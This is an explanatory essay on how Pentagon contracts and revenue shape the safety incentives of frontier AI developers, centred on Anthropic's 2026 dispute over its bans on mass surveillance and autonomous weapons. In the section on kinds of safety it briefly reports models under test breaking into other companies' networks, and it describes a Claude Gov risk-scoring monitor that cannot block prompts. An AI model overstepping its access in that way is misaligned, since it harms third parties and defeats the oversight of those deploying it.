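# Defense revenue and the safety incentives of frontier AI developers

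## How frontier AI developers came to sell to the military

Since 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has bought AI directly from the companies that train the most capable models. These frontier developers include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI unit. Does the Pentagon's money make them more or less careful about the harm their models can do?

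The hopeful view is that defense revenue makes AI developers more careful. Armed forces cannot plan around a system that fails unpredictably, so they will pay for one that does not. They also know about threats that private companies do not. Anthropic made part of this argument when it announced its own Pentagon award, saying that reliability and steerability are essential in government because the decisions have such high stakes.

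The pessimistic view is that defense revenue makes frontier AI developers less careful. A company that depends on Pentagon money will find it hard to refuse what the Pentagon wants. Talk of a race with China makes every extra month of testing seem to help a rival, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the result.

Safety incentives are anything that rewards or penalizes a developer for working to prevent harm from its models. Defense revenue is income from a defense ministry or a military service, either directly or through a contractor such as the software company Palantir. Government revenue is a wider category, which includes OpenAI's work for NASA and the Treasury even though that work is not defense revenue. A company's dependence on a customer is how much it would lose if that customer left, given what else it could sell and to whom, so a large contract does not by itself make a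 company dependent.

### The companies loosen their rules

Usage restrictions are terms in a developer's contracts or published policies that forbid certain uses of its models. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned all "military and warfare" use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had dropped those words in an unannounced rewrite. Customers still could not use the service to harm people, and OpenAI gave developing or using weapons as an example. The company first said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer. Its spokesman Niko Felix then added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

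Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the new text put legal compliance ahead of safety, when much of what armies do is lawful. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that a ban on weapons alone leaves a company free to supply the command systems around them, and thought it disingenuous to treat the two as separate.

Anthropic kept its general policy but made exceptions to it. In June 2024 it announced contract terms that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons still applied to these agencies. The company's current policy still allows tailored terms for government customers where Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.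 ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commentary for compliance staff, notes that the public cannot find out which exceptions the company has granted.

Google made the largest single change on 4 February 2025, when it removed a pledge from 2018, the year its employees revolted over the Pentagon's Project Maven. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google had promised not to work on weapons, or on surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms". Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, defended the change by citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead. This is a mild case of race framing, which presents AI development as a contest with a rival state in which delay means defeat.

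All three changes came before the Pentagon's large agreements of 2025, so income from those agreements cannot have caused them, though the prospect of income might have. Felix said that OpenAI's new wording was meant to give "the ability to have these discussions", which sounds like a company preparing to sell to a customer. But a sincere belief in defense work would also have favored the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that using AI to defend democracies was of "existential importance". He wrote this during a dispute with the Pentagon that was about to lose his company business. The policy changes alone do not show which motive led to them.

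### The prototype agreements of 2025

OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, also worth up to $200 million each. The office wanted prototypes of "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision instead of answering one question at a time.

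The legal form was an other transaction agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a binding instrument for funding research and prototypes outside many of the rules that govern ordinary military contracts. In an ordinary purchase, the Pentagon specifies what it needs and the supplier delivers it. Under an other transaction agreement, the Pentagon presents a problem, the company proposes a solution, and the two sides negotiate terms such as intellectual property and revise the prototype as they go. Because so many terms are negotiable, a developer can try to include its own usage restrictions, and the Pentagon can try to keep them out.

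The $200 million is a ceiling, the most that an agreement can pay. At signing, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, one percent of that amount, as Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported. It committed the same sum to Anthropic, according to the federal contracts database HigherGov, and to Google, according to the award notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The rest depended on options that the Pentagon could decline, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted of the combined $800 million.

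Nine months later, little had changed. OpenAI's entry in HigherGov, last updated on 31 March 2026, still shows $2.0 million committed in total. The Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, giving OpenAI the two-year term that Anthropic had from the start, and had raised the potential value by one dollar. These entries do not capture all defense revenue. In October 2025, US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a separate one-year agreement for training on an AI platform. HigherGov lists its value as $3.5 million, more than everything committed under the earlier agreement. Still, treating that earlier agreement's "$200 million" as income overstates the amount committed by a factor of a hundred. The usual comparison with OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion a year in mid-2025 is also flawed, because that figure was run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year rather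 than money earned over one.

For a long time, it was unclear what the companies had promised in return. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military operations and threats. The companies would brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and on coming trends, join it in tabletop exercises, and supply "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers the next generation of models might bring.

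Someone who accepts the hopeful answer can cite that exchange as a way of sharing expertise. Khlaaf, by 2026 chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers it a conflict of interest. She told the outlet that the developers' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had tended to emphasize risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race, and that the public needs independent assessment instead. Her objection is strongest when nobody else can see the forecasts, as is normal in military work.

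### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

By July 2025 Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir, and Amodei has said that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to reach them. Anthropic lost this position after it refused in February 2026 to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that bars a supplier from military contracts and that Congress designed to guard against foreign sabotage. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that there were two designations on separate legal grounds. A judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, and an appeals court upheld the other on 25 September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation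 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with seven other companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined the list a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). Several of the eight are not frontier developers. Nvidia designs chips, Oracle mainly sells databases and computing power, and Reflection had yet to release a model to the public. One reason for the long list, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, is to avoid "vendor lock", or reliance on a single supplier. Having eight suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without any one of them, which weakens the bargaining position of a company that wants to insist on conditions.

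The same release describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". The phrase suggests an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the military use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's own policy says. It is unclear how far the eight agreements go in that direction. In a letter to the defense secretary, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms, and asked whether they were the same for all eight companies. OpenAI maintains that its signed agreement rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. Even so, there has been a clear change since June 2025, when an OpenAI official could say that every military use had to follow the company's published policies, including the one against weapons.

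Most military users reach these models through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched with Google's Gemini and did not add OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. People use the portal for planning documents, policy, logistics and travel forms. About 1.3 million people had tried it by May 2026, and in September it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures measure habitual use, which matters to a seller, but they are weak evidence about revenue and no evidence of how well the models perform.

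### Why AI firms want the Pentagon as a customer

The sums committed so far are small, so revenue must be only part of the attraction. The best evidence of AI firms' motives predates the boom. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed 111 people at American AI firms and interviewed 15. About 79 percent of those surveyed agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer, although most also found its contracts slower to win and more expensive to perform than commercial ones. Revenue was the only reason that every interviewee gave, followed by credibility with other buyers, the wish to contribute to national security, and interest in hard problems.

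Credibility is an often overlooked reason to sell to the military. An interviewee at a large software company told Bowne that a Pentagon contract was more valuable than another contract for the same amount, because the Pentagon's approval persuades commercial customers that a product is secure. The head of a start-up was content with very low margins on military work for the same reason. If such firms lost the Pentagon as a customer, they would lose its endorsement as well as the contract. Roughly 65 percent of those asked were at least somewhat comfortable with lethal use of their products, so ethical worries were weaker than the publicity around Project Maven might suggest. Several interviewees who hesitated were thinking of public opinion.

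The study's participants volunteered, Bowne worked for the Pentagon and told them so, and the sample covered AI firms of every size rather than focusing on frontier developers. The study is therefore a guide to the kinds of motive at work, but it doesn't show how strong each one is at OpenAI or Google in 2026.

### Four kinds of safety

"Safety" covers several things in this debate, and a single contract can improve one of them while damaging another.

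Reliability is how consistently a model does the task its user set, under the conditions of use. Leaving the one report that mattered out of a summary of fifty intelligence reports is an example of a reliability failure. Soldiers have good reason to care about such failures, and in 2024 the Marine Corps was worried enough to tell its people to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

Safeguards against misuse limit what a user can get a model to do. They include usage restrictions in contracts and policies, and refusals, in which the model declines a request. The buyer and the developer may want opposite things from these safeguards. If a model declines to help an officer plan a strike, the officer sees a broken tool, but the safeguard may have worked as the developer intended. Two of the documents released to The Intercept contained a request that OpenAI keep refusals of military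 requests to a minimum. The Pentagon and OpenAI both replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. That may well be true, but someone drafting documents for the deal evidently saw refusals as a defect to reduce.

Alignment is how closely a model's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. It differs from reliability because a badly aligned model can still finish every task it gets. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' computer networks. A customer who checked only whether the job got done could miss such behavior, so demand for reliable systems does not necessarily create demand for aligned ones.

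The last is the pace of development and release, meaning how fast developers build more capable models and how long they test each one before people use it. Defense money could speed up the next model without making any given model less safe. Pentagon officials have openly favored speed. One told Vincent in August 2026 that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to get existing models to users. A month later, its top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Quick adoption inside the Pentagon need not make developers train models faster, unless the department starts buying from whichever company delivers the newest model first.

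## How dependent the developers are on defense money

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the standard account of dependence, called resource dependence theory, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). No organization produces everything it needs, so it has to get money, supplies, permits and labor from outsiders. An outsider who provides something important can ask for something in return.

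How much an outsider can ask of an organization depends partly on how much the resource it provides matters. Pfeffer and Salancik distinguished a resource's size, meaning its share of everything the organization buys or sells, from its criticality, meaning whether the organization could carry on without it. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but few offices could work without it. It also matters who controls the resource and can withhold it, and whether the organization can get it elsewhere. Dependence can be mutual, so a buyer with no other supplier has little power even over a seller that needs its orders to survive.

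The Pentagon almost entirely controls the 2025 agreements and can decline to spend most of the money. It also decides who may work on secret projects. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled on the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. But the developers have plenty of other customers.

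### How much revenue comes from government

Among frontier developers, SpaceX gets the largest known share of its revenue from government. It absorbed xAI in February 2026, and US agencies provided 20.9 percent of the combined company's 2025 revenue, or about $3.9 billion of roughly $18.7 billion. The share was 24.2 percent in 2024 and 25.2 percent in 2023. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* notes that the total includes the past results of xAI and the social network X, so the share would probably be higher for the older SpaceX business alone.

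Much of this money has nothing to do with AI. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the national security launch program and all five of NASA's cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station. It also sells the government Starshield, a satellite network adapted from its Starlink internet service. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million allowed under xAI's contract in one year, that would be only about 1 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

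SpaceX's launch business could still affect its decisions about AI. Executives who wanted to refuse a military use of Grok would have to consider the company's launch contracts. The Pentagon would have to consider those contracts too, because it relies on SpaceX for nearly all of its larger launches. SpaceX has more government revenue to lose than Anthropic does, but it is also harder for the Pentagon to punish.

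SpaceX's mix of customers is also changing. The investment firm InterCapital lists a deal under which Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $45 billion for computing power through May 2029. Spread over three years, that would be up to $15 billion a year, almost four times what all US agencies together paid SpaceX in 2025.

OpenAI's known Pentagon contracts are tiny by comparison. The ceiling of the 2025 agreement, spread over two years, is $100 million a year, or 1 percent of OpenAI's run-rate revenue in mid-2025. The money the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI by March 2026, including the Cyber Command agreement, comes to about 0.05 percent. These figures exclude sales through contractors and the classified agreement of May 2026, so they are not OpenAI's total defense revenue.

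Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports its cloud division's sales but doesn't list government customers separately. Alphabet's total revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so the $200 million ceiling would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. Google also shares a Pentagon cloud computing contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, with a joint ceiling of $9 billion over more than five years. If Google won a quarter of that, it would add roughly another tenth of a percent to Alphabet's annual revenue.

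Palantir is more dependent on government money. About 55 percent of its 2024 revenue came from government customers in the United States and abroad. A company this dependent could not lose its government business without major changes.

| Company | Share of revenue | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | About 55% | All government customers, US and foreign, in 2024 |
| SpaceX | 20.9% | All US agencies in 2025, including launches |
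| Anthropic | About 2.6% | Expected public-sector revenue for 2026, against run-rate revenue in March |
| OpenAI | At most 1% | Yearly ceiling of the 2025 Pentagon agreement, against run-rate revenue in mid-2025 |
| Google | Under 0.1% | Entire ceiling of the 2025 Pentagon agreement, against Alphabet's 2024 revenue |

Of the five figures, only those for Palantir and SpaceX are income the companies actually received, and none measures defense revenue alone.

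### The contract itself

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers a way to estimate how much revenue a developer could lose. Its agreement, like OpenAI's, was worth at most $100 million a year. That was at most about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which was about $19 billion in March 2026, just after the break with the Pentagon. The company had expected more than $500 million a year in recurring revenue from the whole public sector, including civilian agencies, or about 2.6 percent of its run-rate revenue.

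Both shares then shrank as the company grew. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before it first sells shares to the public.) *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which brings the nine-month total to $33.1 billion. Nine months of the Pentagon ceiling would be $75 million, or about 0.2 percent of that total.

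Anthropic has much bigger customers than the Pentagon. Nolan notes that the top five accounted for about a quarter of revenue over those nine months, an average of some $1.65 billion each, which is 22 times the Pentagon's ceiling for the same period. About 250 customers spent at least $10 million over twelve months and more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed at signing would put it in the lower part of the latter group, though this figure excludes what the military spent on Claude through Palantir and other contractors.

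The Pentagon has since carried out much of its threat to take its business elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Figures from Mowshowitz and Nolan imply that Anthropic's revenue meanwhile rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, so commercial growth far exceeded any revenue lost from the Pentagon.

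The Pentagon provides too little of a developer's revenue to give the developer much financial reason to lower or raise its safety standards. The Pentagon's payments are also too small to fund much research on reliability. To have a large effect in either direction, it would have to offer larger contracts or something besides money.

Enforcing its usage policies against ordinary customers puts far more of Anthropic's income at risk than refusing the Pentagon does. The company estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking those policies, according to Nolan. Applied to nine months of revenue, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not all of this money came from forbidden uses, but cutting off a customer puts all of that customer's spending at risk. Anthropic has also said that it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting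 off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, roughly equal to its expected public-sector revenue.

A company can get a small share of its revenue from one customer while one of its divisions depends heavily on that customer. The National Security Agency's reported $10 million payment to the security company RSA, for instance, was small beside RSA's total sales but large for the division that received it. Similarly, the jobs of a developer's public-sector staff may depend on government contracts, and these staff often negotiate the terms. The share of the developer's revenue that comes from defense would not reflect their influence inside the company or the value of the Pentagon's endorsement in winning commercial customers.

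### Pressure through other customers

In March 2026 Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement and a thousand times the amount committed at signing, so the loss of the Pentagon's own money could not explain the forecast. The forecast mainly reflected the risk that other companies that sell to the government would drop Anthropic to protect their own contracts.

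Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, explained the estimate in a declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers decided that they only had to stop using Claude in work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars would be at risk. The losses would be much larger if customers decided that any dealings with Anthropic could endanger their government contracts. Rao thought defense contractors were the most likely to take this broader view, and estimated that Anthropic could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from them and from other customers that depend on the Pentagon. His team's total accounted for how likely each customer was to take the broader view, so the "multiple billions" were an expected loss across the whole business, not a worst case.

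Anthropic sounded much calmer with its customers. On 5 March, four days before the company sued, Amodei wrote that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. The two statements are compatible, because a cautious customer may leave even if the law does not require it. Rao said that law firms were already suggesting that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Still, the company had an interest in playing down the danger when addressing customers and in stressing it to the judge it was asking for emergency relief.

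The cases in the District Court's order show that fear spread well beyond the military. One partner, whose contract was worth several million dollars a year to Anthropic, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. Rao added that, according to a major investor, the Pentagon had been asking companies in the investor's portfolio about their use of Claude. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared similar treatment themselves.

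These examples are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the forecast. Some are worried inquiries rather than cancellations, and the only lost contract with a stated value was worth millions, not billions. The trade associations' fears suggest that punishing one supplier can make others more careful about criticizing the Pentagon, an effect that would not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

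The greatest danger to Anthropic came through the cloud companies. Nolan reports that nearly half of its revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon and Google also supply much of its computing power. All three have agreements with the Pentagon. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from all three. Lin called it a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the target, and ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different AI supplier for itself.

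#### Did the losses arrive?

Anthropic's revenue grew in the months that followed, which at first seems to refute the forecast. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reported that Anthropic then "surged past $30 billion in revenue", which must be a run rate, given what the company earned in the first half of the year. Anthropic stated a run rate of about $47 billion in late May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and by July it was over $65 billion, more than three times the March figure.

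But the full set of measures on which Rao based his estimate was never in force for long. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban, and the designation at issue in her court. The government later argued that Anthropic's rising valuation and surviving federal contracts showed that it had suffered no serious harm. Lin answered that both reflected her injunction, and that nothing in the record suggested the company would escape harm if she lifted it. She called the forecast "unrebutted", meaning that the government had produced no evidence against it, but the term does not imply that anyone had checked the customer-by-customer estimates.

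Anthropic's revenue could also grow fast even if the dispute cost it a lot of money. Rao was comparing that revenue with what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute, which nobody can observe. Shortages of computing power make the comparison even harder. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. A company that cannot serve everyone may be able to sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else, and so lose less than the contract was worth.

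One part of Rao's warning did not come true. He feared a spiral in which investors would abandon a company that was losing customers, and customers would avoid one that was struggling to raise money. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion by March. Mowshowitz notes that by October it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. He attributes the slower third-quarter growth to strong competition and the poor reception of some Claude models, not to the Pentagon.

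Anthropic remains exposed to a sudden loss of customer confidence. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and much of its revenue isn't backed by long-term commitments. Its own obligations last longer. According to Franzen, a single equipment lease will cost it about $125.2 billion over five years. Customers can therefore leave much faster than Anthropic can cut its costs, so a loss of confidence among them is more dangerous than the end of one military contract.

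Anthropic told investors much the same in its October prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might postpone purchases, decide against them, or insist on extra protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is evidence that Anthropic recognizes the danger, not that it has already lost sales.

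### State powers that need no contract

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard. Customers with no connection to the military therefore lost access too. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restriction, according to Fortune. The department later lifted it, and Anthropic brought the models back.

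It would be a mistake to count the June restriction as a drawback of depending on defense money, because the Commerce Department did not need a contract with Anthropic to impose it. A developer that had never sold anything to the Pentagon would have been just as exposed, and one that gave up all its defense revenue would gain no protection from export controls.

Anthropic's prospectus lists many similar risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warned of investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment of its employees in visa decisions. It also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, the White House's framework for AI models before release, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The company wrote that its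 public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures", and that it expected to keep speaking about AI policy.

The company did link some of these risks to its government sales, telling investors that officials might treat it worse when awarding contracts and that agencies could change their view of the company or its technology. In the version Reuters saw in early October, it said it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February measures. That is less specific than the billions its executives had described in court.

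Besides government payments, SpaceX depends on launch licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration and permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use radio frequencies for its satellites. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) sets Anthropic's warnings beside SpaceX's prospectus, which stresses the importance of strong relationships. A company in SpaceX's position might accept unwelcome terms in an AI contract to keep officials friendly, even if the contract paid almost nothing. This motive would be hard to detect from outside, because officials need not make an explicit threat.

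### Dependence and the decision to refuse

The share of revenue at stake does not by itself explain which developers resisted the Pentagon. If it did, the companies with the least at stake should have found it easiest to refuse. Anthropic did refuse, giving up an agreement worth at most half a percent of its run-rate revenue. But the 2025 agreement was worth far less to Google relative to its size, and Google was among the companies that accepted classified work for "lawful operational use" in May 2026. OpenAI also signed, with at most about 1 percent of its revenue at stake under the earlier agreement.

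Other motives must account for much of the difference. Executives may believe in the military's mission or want to keep a rival out, and by May they had all seen what happened to Anthropic. According to the District Court's order, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. A developer that refused alone would lose the business without necessarily preventing the use it objected to.

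Who controls the company also matters, because shareholders who dislike losing revenue may press managers to give in. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. New investors will therefore find it hard to force a change of policy over a lost contract. But this protection does not make a company refuse, as Google signed even though Alphabet's two founders also hold a majority of its votes.

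## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to bring Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company it would have to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz called the Pentagon's wording highly unusual for a contract.

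Anthropic's rules for the military were by then much looser than its rules for everyone else. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection, and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining bans had been in those terms from the start, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance and a $200 million agreement while the bans were in force. Anthropic was therefore refusing a change to terms that both sides had worked under for about two years. That makes the dispute the best available test of what a developer loses by keeping a safeguard.

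The bans in dispute were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude. The government version of the model, Claude Gov, came with a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

### What each side wanted to protect

The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company should not decide how the military uses its technology. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can remove the president who commands it, whereas Anthropic's executives are unelected and can change their usage policy whenever they like. Pete Hegseth accused them of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a calmer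 version of the case for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier of mission-critical technology keeps control over lawful uses of it.

The Pentagon also feared that the software would fail soldiers in the field. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports identified the contractor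 as Palantir and the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic answered that the law does not yet cover what AI makes possible. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this too. The company objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because it thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone. Amodei did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models reliable enough, but the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

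Amodei also denied wanting a veto. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The Pentagon had weak evidence for its worry about failure in the field. Before the government acted, Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. The proposal for real-time exceptions would have made the bans more flexible. But a commander might reasonably dislike having to call a company during an operation, and answering such calls would have meant the company was judging individual operations.

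The argument about who decides is harder to dismiss, because it would hold even if Anthropic had behaved perfectly. It explains why a government would not buy from a supplier that sets conditions, and Anthropic accepted that. But the Pentagon also needed to justify punishing the supplier, and the argument does not provide a reason for that.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Amodei and Michael traded draft contract language by email from December. Lin, the judge in San Francisco, later described the tone as respectful. In January Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include an any-lawful-use clause, and newspapers reported the disagreement.

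On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to take Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth would be calling Claude a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other.

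At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth followed about an hour later with the designation and the ban on contractors doing business with the company.

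Civilian agencies that were not involved in the dispute complied within days. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked Claude, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work involving Anthropic's models.

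Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That day, Anthropic received the designation letter, and the press published an internal memo in which Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Amodei apologized for the memo's tone in *A statement from Dario Amodei* and said he had written it within hours of the government's announcements. He also promised to supply the military with Claude at nominal cost, with engineers to support it, for as long as the transition took.

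That promise gave up the strongest threat a supplier has. The Pentagon depended on Claude for classified work at the time, and Anthropic could have tried to cut off its access when the contract ended. Amodei had good reason not to, since doing so would have endangered troops during a war and confirmed everything Michael had written about the company. But the promise let the Pentagon replace Claude at its own pace.

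### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Congress requires disputes under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts soon issued opposing rulings.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the government from acting while a case continues. It restored the situation as it was on 27 February, before the announcements, and expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers through ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military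 gets vital AI during an active conflict.

#### Lin's judgment in August

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the legal test, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if the company had kept quiet.

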